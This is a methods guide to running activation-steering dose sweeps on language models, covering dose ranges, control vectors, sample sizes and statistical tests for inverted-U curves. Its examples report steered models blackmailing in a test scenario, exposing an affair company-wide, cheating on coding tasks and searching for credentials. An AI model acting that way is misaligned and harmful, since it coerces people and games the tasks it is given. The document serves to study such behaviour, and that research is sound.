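The decisions that most affect a sweep come before any results. A sweep can miss a peak if its doses are too far apart. Too wide a range can break the model, which can itself produce a peak. With too few runs, a fall of 15 percentage points can look like noise. It helps to settle the range first, then the doses, the tasks and the controls, because these determine how many runs the sweep needs.

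### A pilot to fix the range

The pilot establishes the largest dose in each direction at which the model still writes coherent text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching only below it. Typical signs of degeneration are text dominated by a few tokens or replies that no longer depend on the prompt.

A binary search quickly finds the highest dose at which the text stays coherent. If the text is coherent at 0.1, the researcher tries 0.2, and if that fails, 0.15. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use this method in *Steer Like the LLM* to find the coefficient that gives a target coherence. It assumes that coherence only falls as the dose rises, as Bas and Novak found across 50 behaviours.

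Each vector needs its own pilot. In Bas and Novak's experiments, vectors for misaligned behaviour lost their effect at lower coefficients than vectors for style. A vector built from more examples could also tolerate a larger coefficient, so rebuilding a vector means repeating the pilot. The pilot should use the same tasks as the main sweep, since a dose that leaves a one-paragraph reply intact might still disrupt a thirty-step coding session.

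Coherent text doesn't guarantee that the model's abilities are intact. Sprejer and colleagues found that the least coherent answers were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, while the most coherent were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, so coherence accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Coherence should therefore also be scored at every dose of the main sweep.

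A stricter approach is to limit how much ability the model may lose. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and allowed a dose only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a limit on three benchmarks. Raj then froze the chosen settings and tested them on new questions. Of the nonzero settings chosen under a 1-point limit, 37.5 per cent both kept their effect on behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 per cent under a 3-point limit. A change of 1 point is hard to measure with about 1,500 questions per benchmark, so many settings probably passed the stricter limit by luck.

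Raj's method suits choosing a dose for practical use, but it would distort a sweep that measures task quality. Its limit on lost accuracy removes the doses at which quality falls, so a true inverted U would look like a curve that only rises. Coherence, rather than task quality, should determine the range of doses in such a sweep.

### Placing the doses

If the pilot shows coherent text from −0.1 to +0.1, a reasonable grid is

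−0.10, −0.05, −0.025, −0.01, 0, +0.01, +0.025, +0.05, +0.10.

The doses are closer together near zero because Sofroniew and colleagues found some of their sharpest changes there, including the peak in blackmail at about +0.025 of "angry". A grid of 0, +0.05 and +0.1 would have missed that peak and shown either a peak in the wrong place or a steady decline, depending on how fast the blackmail rate fell afterwards. Small doses are also more likely to stay within the feature's natural range.

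Raj used nine evenly spaced doses. Scaled to the same range, they would be 0.025 apart, with one dose on the anger peak and none between it and zero. That is enough to notice the peak but not to locate it well. The uneven grid covers the side of the peak nearer zero a little better, but it is worse on the other side, where it has no dose between +0.05 and +0.1.

Negative doses are needed because the prompt alone may already have pushed the model past a peak in the dose-response curve. If so, only negative doses would show the rising side of the curve.

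The peak may also differ between tasks. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the strength at which a given token becomes most likely depends on the prompt. If behaviour works the same way, averaging over tasks would make the peak look lower and wider. Every task should therefore get the same doses, so that the researcher can also plot each task separately.

If the first sweep shows a bend, a second sweep with more doses around it is worthwhile, but it needs to repeat the original doses too, because part of the first peak's height is probably due to chance.

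### Crossing dose with difficulty

To test Yerkes and Dodson's claim that the best dose falls as the task gets harder, the researcher has to run the whole grid on both easy and hard problems.

The cleanest way to vary difficulty is to change one aspect of a single task, as Yerkes and Dodson did with the light in their boxes. For example, the model could trace a variable's value through five lines of code or fifty. Problems from different sources may also differ in subject, length and answer format, any of which could interact with the dose.

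Another option is to sort existing problems by how often the unsteered model solves them, but the dose-zero results must then come from fresh runs. Suppose that steering has no effect, every problem has a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the researcher sorts the problems by running each one once. The failures go into the "hard" group and the successes into the "easy" group. If the same runs serve as the dose-zero results, the hard group scores 0 per cent at dose zero and the easy group 100, while both score about 50 at every other dose. Steering then appears to help with hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

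Easy problems also need room to improve, since a curve that starts at 99 per cent can only stay level or fall.

Researchers should record the expected peak before the sweep starts. Sun, Li and colleagues expected an inverted U but used the results to locate its peak. A riskier prediction would be that quality peaks at +0.05 or higher on the easy problems and at +0.01 or lower on the hard ones. A peak at the same dose for both, for example, would contradict this.

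Naming the peak in advance also guards against the common mistake of treating noise as a peak. Suppose the true success rate is 70 per cent at all nine doses and the researcher runs each dose 50 times. On average, the highest of the nine scores will be about 80 per cent and the lowest about 60. A researcher who picked the peak after seeing the scores would find a 20-point difference even though the dose had no effect.

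### Control vectors

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a change in behavior after adding the "desperate" vector may not be due to desperation. Each control in the table addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Result if the emotion matters | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Little effect | Any push of this size would do |
| Vector rebuilt after shuffling the labels on its source texts | Little effect | The texts or the averaging produce the effect |
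| Vector that changes unrelated output by the same amount | Little effect | General disruption produces the effect |
| Vectors for unrelated concepts | Little effect | Any meaningful direction would do |
| Same vector, opposite sign | Usually the opposite effect | Damage in either direction produces the effect |
| Other vectors for the same emotion | Similar effect | The effect belongs to one set of texts |

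Raj used the first three. The third is useful because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, and a random one may mostly point in directions that have little effect on later layers. Raj matched the vectors on KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's predictions change, using text unrelated to the behaviour. The real vectors had substantially larger effects than all three kinds of control.

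In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show why random vectors are not enough as controls. They gave two models ten worked examples of a task, with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. The task was English-to-Spanish translation for Llama-3.1-8B and changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5-7B. They then added a vector meant to restore the task. For comparison, they added four other vectors of the same length.

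The scores below show how far each vector moved the model towards the right answer, averaged over 64 new prompts. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the vector helped as much as copying in the activations of a correctly prompted model at every later layer.

| Vector added | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled prompts, same query | −0.101 | 0.612 |
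| The same difference, averaged over other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Steering vector for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random vector | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked, scoring 0.824 while the others scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three of the four comparison vectors did at least as well as the intended one. Two of those three also carry information about the right task, so their success is only weak evidence that the effect isn't specific. The third is the vector for a different task, so its success is stronger evidence of this. A researcher who had tested only the random vector as a comparison in Qwen would have seen 0.544 for the intended vector against 0.175 and concluded that the effect was specific.

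These vectors, which were not emotion vectors, were 26 times (Llama) and 77 times (Qwen) as long as the typical difference between the activations for a correct and a shuffled prompt. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. Specificity at one dose may therefore not hold at another, so the controls should cover several doses, including the expected peak and the top of the range.

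Good control vectors for "desperate" would represent concepts with no obvious bearing on pressure or rules, such as cooking or the sea. A vector for "formal" or "curious" is a harder test, because those words also describe a manner of behaving. If "curious" raises cheating as much as "desperate" does, desperation is unlikely to explain the increase.

Random vectors are not always neutral either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The choice of baseline therefore changes the apparent shape of the curve. At the lower strength, steering up and down changed the outcome by +17.1 and −24.4 points compared with no steering, so the downward effect looks larger. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8 points, so the upward effect looks larger.

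A single random vector may also be unusual, so it is better to use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five for each steering vector and reported how much the results varied between draws. For ordinary answers, the average standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, so five draws were plenty there, but a small effect would need more.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for comparing two concepts. Each concept's vector must make that concept more likely relative to the other, and random vectors must not favor either one. "Desperate" and "calm" could meet this standard on a measure of the model's tone, but it is too demanding for blackmail or code quality, since two opposed emotions might both make a model worse at programming.

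The grid already includes negative doses, so testing the opposite sign requires no extra runs. If adding the "desperate" vector raises cheating and subtracting it lowers cheating, general damage to the model is a poor explanation. Damage becomes more plausible if both directions have the same effect.

Testing several vectors for one emotion matters because how a vector is built affects its direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors built for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds worked on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions, and they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. For an emotion, the researcher could build one vector from stories and another from dialogues written by a different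 model.

Predicting which vectors will work would take less work than testing them. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences behind a vector pointed the same way and when the positive and negative examples were well separated. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the average difference and steering success. The two studies measured different properties, so both findings may be right, but neither removes the need to try more than one vector.

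### How many runs

Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of problems at the expected peak and 55 per cent at the top dose. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent runs needed at each dose is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 160.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The middle term is the sum of the single-run variances at each dose. The fall is 0.15.

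With 50 runs per dose, the standard error of the difference is about 9.6 points. A 15-point fall would then give z ≈ 1.6, short of the 1.96 needed for significance, so the study would detect a real fall of this size only about a third of the time. A flat result from 50 runs per dose is weak evidence that performance doesn't fall.

Detecting a smaller fall in the success rate takes far more runs. A fall from 70 to 60 per cent takes about 350 runs per dose, and a fall from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 1,370. Testing whether problem difficulty changes the dose-response curve also takes many runs. If success on hard problems falls from 55 to 40 per cent while success on easy problems stays at 85 per cent, detecting this difference takes about 260 runs in each of the four groups (hard and easy problems, each at two doses).

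Testing many vectors raises the chance of a false positive. With four planned comparisons, dividing the 5 per cent significance level by four raises the required number of runs from 160 to about 227. Holm's method is a somewhat less strict correction. At one strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95 per cent intervals for both directions excluded zero, but the Holm-corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect was significant at the 5 per cent level after correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample size and applies Holm's correction to every comparison.

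### Why more tasks help more than more runs

The calculation above assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to turn out alike. If a model cheats on a task once, it will probably cheat on it again. With k tasks, m runs of each and a within-task correlation of ρ, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and if ρ is 1, every run of a task has the same result. Suppose a sweep has seven tasks, the number Sofroniew and colleagues used for reward hacking, with 50 runs of each task per dose and a ρ of 0.2.

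| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 350 | 32 |
| 7 | 500 | 3,500 | 35 |
| 35 | 10 | 350 | 125 |
| 70 | 5 | 350 | 194 |

The 350 runs give an effective sample size of only about 32 independent runs. Running the same seven tasks ten times as often would barely increase that number, while spreading the original 350 runs over 70 tasks would make it six times as large.

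A correction of this size is plausible. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. This roughly threefold increase is close to the one for the seven tasks with 50 runs each.

The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty when comparing two doses. A sweep uses the same tasks at every dose, so the researcher can average the change on each task, which removes differences between tasks that are the same at both doses. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and it should work even better for one model at two doses. If the tasks' success rates at the two doses have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the 15-point fall across the seven tasks drops from about 12 points to 6.

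Adding tasks still helps more than repeating the same ones. Ten times as many runs of the seven tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 5.2 points, but spreading the same 350 runs over 50 tasks would reduce it to 3.8. Seven tasks also give a poor estimate of how much the effect varies between tasks, so the usual threshold of 1.96 rises to about 2.45. If the pilot includes enough tasks, it can be used to estimate both ρ and the correlation between doses.

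Turning off random sampling does not solve the noise problem, because repeats then add no information and the curve itself can change. If a dose raises the probability of a one-word answer from 45 to 55 per cent, a model that always picks the likelier word goes from never giving that answer to always giving it, which turns a gentle slope into a threshold. Miller advises leaving the sampling temperature alone and, for answers that need no written reasoning, recording the probability of the right answer instead of sampling an answer.

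Variations on one scenario don't count as separate tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues' six versions of the blackmail prompt all involve the same assistant, company and affair. More versions would show how sensitive the result is to details of that story, but testing whether desperation leads to blackmail more generally would require different stories.

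## Testing whether the curve turns

Showing an inverted U requires evidence that the outcome rises over one part of the dose range and falls over a later part. The usual test doesn't provide it. Researchers fit a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², and report an inverted U if c is negative and statistically significant. But a negative c means only that the curve bends downwards, which is also true of a curve that rises and then levels off.

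### Why a significant parabola is not enough

The function 1 − e^(−x) rises towards 1 and never falls. This table compares it with the parabola that fits it best.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Fitted parabola | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The parabola, 0.04 + 0.61x − 0.096x², peaks at about x = 3.2 and drops between 3 and 4, where the true values are still rising. The usual statistics don't reveal this error. The fit accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, the peak is inside the tested range, and c is significant even with only five points (p = 0.04). More data at the same five values of x would only make c more significant.

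A parabola can't level off. If it rises steeply and then flattens, it has to turn down soon afterwards, so the data at one end of the range partly determine the slope at the other. Leaving out the point at x = 0 moves the peak from 3.2 to 3.6, although the data near the peak are the same.

In *Bending Over Backwards*, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a published study which reported that people are most creative at work when they use AI a moderate amount. In the study, 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. Thirty-eight per cent of the workers scored below 2 for AI use, and fewer than 10 per cent scored 6 or more. The steep rise in creativity among the many low scorers produced the apparent decline among the few high scorers. When Simonsohn refitted the parabola without the low scorers, the inverted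 U disappeared.

### Testing for a rise and a fall

*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007; journal version 2010) proposed a stricter test. The researcher still fits a parabola but then calculates its slope, b + 2cx, at the lowest and highest doses. An inverted U requires a significantly positive slope at the lowest dose and a significantly negative one at the highest. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the peak must lie inside the tested range. The test also works with yes-or-no outcomes if the sample is large.

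The stricter test can give noticeably weaker evidence of a turn than c alone. In data on income and inequality from 29 countries, c was 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the high-income end was only 1.85 standard errors below zero. The inverted U was still significant.

However, the test depends on the parabola being roughly the right shape. In the example above, the fitted slope at x = 4 is −0.16. If each of the five values had a standard error of 0.05, this slope would have a standard error of about 0.056, and the test would show a significant fall even though the curve never falls.

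In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) replaced the parabola with two straight lines, one for low doses and one for high. The test finds an inverted U if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are significant. The true curve doesn't have to be straight on either side, because each line only estimates the average slope there. The fit must not force the lines to meet, because then the data on one side would affect the slope on the other.

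It is hard to choose where to divide the data. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) points out that trying every breakpoint and keeping the one that fits best produces too many false bends. Simonsohn instead uses what he calls the Robin Hood procedure. In the current R function, *twolines*, the procedure starts at the highest point of a smooth curve fitted to the data, then moves the breakpoint to give the weaker line more statistical power and the stronger line less.

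Yair Heller found a case in which the first version of the test gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time, because the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume that the noise is the same everywhere. Steering sweeps need this correction because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on the success rate. A single run has a variance of 0.25 when the success rate is 50 per cent and about 0.05 when it is 95 per cent.

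Another approach also drops the lines and uses only the order of the doses. The researcher finds the best-fitting curve that never falls by averaging the rates at neighbouring doses wherever the higher dose has the lower rate. They then measure how much worse this curve fits than a model with a separate rate for every dose, and do the same for the best-fitting curve that never rises. If both curves fit significantly worse, the true curve turns somewhere.

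A test for a turn only works if the null hypothesis is a curve that never turns. Davidov (2026), in *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, shows that a test of a flat line against an "umbrella", a rise followed by a fall, can reject the flat line when the true curve only rises or only falls. A curve that rises all the way could therefore be mistaken for an inverted U. Davidov calls this a Type III error, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is also false.

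MCP-Mod, the method most familiar from drug trials, has the same limitation when used to look for a peak. *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2013) extended it to yes-or-no outcomes. Before the trial, researchers choose several candidate curves, such as a straight line, a plateau and a parabola. For each curve, they calculate a weighted sum of the results, with weights chosen to make the sum as large as possible relative to its noise if that curve is the true one. They compare the largest of these sums with a threshold that allows for having tried several curves. If it passes, they fit the curves that passed and either choose between them or average them.

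The test in MCP-Mod is for any effect of dose, so a significant result for the parabola isn't evidence that the response falls after a peak. Pinheiro and colleagues reanalysed a migraine trial with a placebo and seven doses, using four monotonic candidate curves and a parabola that peaked at 125 mg. All five were significant, but the share of patients free of pain after two hours was highest at the top dose of 200 mg (36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on placebo), and a monotonic curve fitted better than the parabola.

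MCP-Mod is better suited to its original purpose of establishing that a drug works and estimating a useful dose. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) accepts it for this, and reports its developers' advice to use three to seven candidate curves. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) warns that the method can lose a lot of power if none of the candidates is close to the true curve. Researchers know much less about the likely shape of a steering curve than about the likely shape of a drug's dose-response curve.

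### A recommendation for nine doses

The two-lines test, with the breakpoint set at a peak the researcher predicted in advance, is the best choice for a sweep of about nine doses with yes-or-no outcomes. These fictional results come from 200 independent runs at each dose.

| Dose | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.025 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.025 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (%) | 44 | 52 | 57 | 63 | 66 | 70 | 68 | 64 | 55 |
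| Best never-falling fit (%) | 44 | 52 | 57 | 63 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 |

Suppose the researcher predicted a peak at +0.01 and included that dose in both lines. The left-hand line rises by 2.3 percentage points for every 0.01 of dose, with a standard error of 0.4. The right-hand line falls by 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Both slopes are more than three standard errors from zero, so the curve passes the test.

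The order-based test would miss this fall. The misfit of the never-falling curve, measured as twice the difference in log-likelihood, is 11.6, below the threshold of about 13.2 that chance would exceed in one sweep out of twenty if the dose had no effect. Reaching that threshold at the same success rates would take about 230 runs per dose. The order-based test is less sensitive because it allows for a fall between any two doses, whereas the two-lines test is designed to detect one predicted fall.

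The two-lines test also makes no assumption about the curve's shape, and it gives the rise and fall in percentage points, so readers can judge their size. Its main weakness is that the outermost doses have the most influence on each fitted line. The test can also miss a fall confined to part of one side, because each line averages over its whole side.

The breakpoint has to come from outside the test data, because putting it at the highest score would make even a flat curve seem to rise and fall. A researcher with no prediction of where the curve turns can choose the breakpoint using half of the tasks and run the test on the other half.

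If there are too few tasks to split, the order-based test is the better option. Because the same tasks appear at every dose, the researcher can calculate the test's threshold by shuffling the dose labels within each task many times, keeping together all of a task's runs at the same dose. The two-lines test should use standard errors clustered by task.

### The best dose looks better than it is

Even when a test finds no peak, a researcher may want to report the dose that worked best. Its measured score will usually be higher than its true effect, because the dose with the highest score was probably helped partly by chance. The European Medicines Agency attributes the same bias in drug trials to "random highs".

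Suppose that steering has no effect, so the unsteered model and all seven doses have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and that a researcher tests each on a separate set of 164 problems. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 164), or 3.8 percentage points. The highest of seven independent scores is on average 1.35 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best dose would appear to score about 65 per cent, on average about 5 points more than the unsteered model.

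E-STEER's HumanEval test had these dimensions, seven settings and 164 problems, but it used the same problems at every setting. This reduces the bias, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers every score together. If the results at any two doses have a correlation of r across problems, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it from 5.2 to 2.3 points, which is still almost as large as many of the gains researchers report from steering.

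Choosing the dose on one half of the tasks and estimating accuracy at that dose on the other half removes the bias. The unsteered score should come from the second half too. Splitting each task's runs instead isn't enough to predict performance on new tasks, because the chosen dose may happen to suit the tasks in the sweep.

Splitting the problems in half makes each score less precise, since a score from 82 problems has a standard error of 5.4 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates recovers some of that precision. If the two halves favour different doses, the average describes the method of choosing a dose rather than any one dose, and the sweep probably can't identify a single best one.

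Fitting a curve through all the doses also reduces the bias, because a lucky score counts for less when the scores at neighbouring doses are lower. MCP-Mod limited the bias this way in the simulations that the European Medicines Agency reviewed, but a badly chosen curve introduces a different bias.

### Many vectors, outcomes and doses

A sweep of six vectors and three outcomes at eight nonzero doses allows 144 comparisons with the unsteered model. If steering had no effect, about seven of these would still be significant at the 5 per cent level, and reporting only those seven would make the sweep look successful.

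The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. Testing each curve once, using all of its doses, reduces the 144 comparisons to 18. The researcher can also name a few of these as the main tests before the sweep and describe the rest as exploratory.

The remaining tests need correction for multiple comparisons if any one of them would be enough to support the finding, as with the claim that at least one emotion vector produces an inverted U. A finding that requires several results together, such as a rise and a fall, needs no correction because requiring both already makes a false positive less likely.

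Suppose that six planned tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.21 and 0.60. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The first two pass, but 0.020 is above 0.05/4, so only two results count as significant. This procedure keeps the chance of even one false positive among the six tests at or below 5 per cent.

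For a broad search, such as a screen of 171 emotion vectors, it may be more useful to limit the share of findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Here it accepts four findings. Some may be wrong, so this looser standard is suitable when the researcher plans to retest them on new tasks. The European Medicines Agency similarly notes that regulators require strict control of false positives in confirmatory trials but not in exploratory ones.

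Not everyone thinks the rate of false positives is the right thing to control. *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017), on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes Heller's correction to the two-lines test and adds that Gelman doesn't accept the framework behind it. A researcher who shares this doubt can report the size of the fall and its uncertainty. In the nine-dose example, the score falls 15 points between doses of +0.01 and +0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 24. A developer learns more from this estimate than from the word "significant", provided that the researcher didn't choose the two doses by looking at the scores.

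### What toxicologists check

Toxicologists have argued for years about whether some chemicals have effects at low doses that disappear or reverse at higher ones. In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) examined the bends that an earlier review had found in dose-response curves. That review had applied six checks to 179 data sets from live-animal studies with at least five dose groups, and only 10 passed all six. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group had probably caused the apparent bend.

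| Toxicologists' check | Use in a steering sweep |
|---|---|
| Could the bend be noise around a flat line? | Carries over |
| Could it be noise around a curve that never turns? | Carries over |
| Could one outlying dose explain it? | Carries over |
| Is the change in one direction smaller than 5 per cent? | Carries over with a different limit |
| Is the curve too steep to be plausible? | Does not carry over |
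| Does the curve change direction more than once? | Carries over as a warning sign |

Checking for an outlying dose is easy and would have exposed a weakness in the nine-dose example. Without the result at the highest dose, +0.10, the right-hand line falls almost as steeply, by 1.5 points per 0.01 of dose, but its standard error rises to 1.2. The fall could then be due to chance, so the case for an inverted U depends on the dose that is also most likely to damage the model.

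A curve that fails this check may still bend. In one study in the EFSA review, caffeine made mice more active at every dose except the highest. That result fails the check, but More and colleagues still accepted the bend because researchers know that caffeine acts on different targets at high doses. In the nine-dose example, a second sweep could add a dose at +0.075.

The 5 per cent limit has no special meaning for language models. A fall of 2 percentage points might matter a great deal for blackmail but very little for a coding benchmark, so before the sweep the researcher should set, for each outcome, the smallest fall worth reporting.

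The steepness check relies on knowing how quickly animals' bodies can respond to a dose, and no comparable limit exists for models. On the list-summing task, Sonnet went from never cheating to always cheating within a narrow range of doses. Repeated changes of direction are a better reason for suspicion than steepness, since noise often produces a zigzag. But a model could also move through several kinds of behaviour as the dose rises, so a zigzag that reappears in new runs is worth investigating.

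More and colleagues didn't treat these checks as decisive. They saw no sign of a real bend in two data sets on liver changes in rats, even though both had passed five of the six checks and a separate statistical method had given a probability of a bend above 75 per cent. They also point out that statistics from one study don't reflect whether an independent study found the same thing. A steering researcher can test whether the turn appears again with new tasks and a second vector for the same emotion.

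## Explaining a curve that bends or reverses

A bend that reappears with new tasks and a second vector is probably real, but it could have several causes. One is an optimal level of something like arousal. This takes the most evidence to establish, because each of the other causes can produce the same curve without it.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Another action takes over | The other action becomes common as the first declines |
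| The vector also triggers a brake | The model still brings up the act but refuses to do it |
| The model loses coherence | Writing degrades at the dose where the curve turns |
| The grader misreads the text | A stricter rubric removes the bend |
| The vector stands in for a situation | The effect changes direction from one kind of test to another |
| An arousal-like optimum | Different vectors peak at the same measured arousal |

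### Three actions and one dose

Suppose a model has three options in the blackmail test, and we steer it toward anger. At dose zero it does nothing in 90 per cent of runs, blackmails the officer in 9 per cent and exposes the affair to the whole company in 1 per cent. Steering multiplies each of these chances by e^(push × dose), where the push is 0 for doing nothing, 1 for blackmail and 2 for exposure. Each result is then divided by the total so that the chances add up to 1 again. (A language model turns its scores for tokens into probabilities in the same way.) The dose is in arbitrary units, and the chances are rounded.

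| Chance (%) at dose | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 90 | 74 | 34 | 13 | 3 |
| Blackmails the officer | 9 | 20 | 32 | 27 | 14 |
| Tells the whole company | 1 | 6 | 34 | 60 | 84 |
| **Any harm** | 10 | 26 | 66 | 87 | 97 |

Blackmail rises from 9 to 32 per cent and then falls to 14, even though every increase in dose makes it likelier relative to doing nothing. The reason is that an action's chance changes, per unit of dose, by

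chance × (its own push − the average push),

where the average counts each action in proportion to its current chance. At dose zero the average push is 0.11, well below blackmail's push of 1, so blackmail gains. As exposure becomes more common, the average climbs. It passes 1 at a dose of ½ ln 90, or about 2.25, where exposure is exactly as likely as doing nothing, and from then on blackmail loses. Nothing in this model has broken down, and there is no level of anger at which it works best.

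The rarest action has a surprisingly large effect on the curve. If exposure started at 0.1 per cent instead of 1, with the difference going to blackmail, the peak would move to a dose of 3.4 and reach 62 per cent. Fifty unsteered runs would probably contain no exposures in either case, so the researcher could not tell them apart at dose zero. A vector that pushed toward exposure no more strongly than toward blackmail would produce no peak. That may be why "desperate" steering did not bend Sonnet's blackmail curve as "angry" steering did.

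The example shows that competition between actions can produce an inverted U. It doesn't prove that competition caused the reversal in Sonnet's "angry" curve, where company-wide disclosure also replaced blackmail at high doses. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning, which would be a kind of damage.

A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by removing the model's means of emailing the whole company. In the example, blackmail would then keep rising, to 49 per cent at a dose of 2.25 and 85 per cent at a dose of 4. If anger instead disrupts planning, blackmail should still fall. The researcher would have to read the transcripts, because the model might find some other rash thing to do. A second check needs only the counts from the original sweep. Under the arithmetic above, the logarithm of the ratio of exposures to blackmails rises in a straight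 line with the dose, whereas a sudden loss of planning would probably produce a kink.

### The theory of steering strength

Individual tokens compete in the same way, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified transformer. The model has one vector for each text and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token. Besides perfect training, they assume that the vocabulary divides into concepts of equal size, that each text contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is likelier after a text that shares its concept. The steered probability of a token z is then proportional to

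p(z) × e^(αM(z)),

where p(z) is its unsteered probability and M(z) is the logarithm of how many times likelier the token typically is after texts with the target concept than after texts without it. If "grief" has a 4 per cent chance after sad texts and a 1 per cent chance after the others, M is ln 4, and each unit of α multiplies its weight by four. This is the formula for the three actions, with M as the push.

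Most tokens, like blackmail, are therefore most likely at a single strength. The exceptions are the tokens with the largest M, which only become more likely as α rises, and those with the smallest M, which only become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Some peak at a negative strength, so a sweep of positive strengths would show only the decline.

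The target concept's total probability keeps rising along its S-shaped curve, while the probability of a concept that contains none of the extreme tokens falls to zero at both ends. (In the paper's text, such a concept returns to its unsteered level, but the formula gives zero.) So a narrow outcome can peak even when a broader one does not. Blackmail is one of many ways to act on anger, while "any hostile act" is closer to a whole concept, so measuring the broader outcome is a simple way to check whether a bend comes from defining the outcome too narrowly.

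The theory also roughly predicts how plain damage grows near dose zero. The increase in cross-entropy is α² times half the variance of M among the tokens to which the model gives high probability, averaged over texts. A vector does little harm if it pushes all the plausible next tokens about equally, and more if it strongly favours some of them. Doubling a small dose in either direction should roughly quadruple the damage. If this kind of damage lowers task quality by 1 point at +0.02, it should lower it by about 4 points at +0.04, with similar losses at the matching negative doses. Task scores needn't follow cross-entropy closely, but a curve that falls steeply on only one side of zero probably has some other cause.

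Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, depression, evil and lying. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around dose zero and flattened at large strengths. Token probabilities rose and fell as expected, although each plot shows only eight tokens, chosen from the likeliest at a very high strength. The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared less reliably, though still more often than not, and was cleaner for joy than for lying.

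The experiments support the shape of the token curves better than they support the explanation for it. In the theory, the tokens with the largest M dominate at high strengths. In the real models this held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer. This may be because the simplified transformer has no layers above the steered one. Applying the theory to behaviour requires a further assumption, since the theorem covers only the next token and a blackmail attempt is a long chain of tokens.

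### A feature that suggests an act and marks it as wrong

Anthropic explains the bend in its credential-search curve by suggesting that one feature has two roles. The "unsafe and risky code" feature seems to represent both the content of a forbidden act and people's disapproval of it. A small increase in the feature makes the idea more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large increase also engages whatever produces guilt or refusal, which eventually outweighs the first effect. Clark explained the behavior of shocked rats similarly, proposing that the shock both informed and agitated the animal.

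In a fictional example, the share of runs in which the model carries out the act is the share in which it considers the act, multiplied by the share of those in which it doesn't refuse.

| Dose | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the act (%) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Refuses, of those runs (%) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
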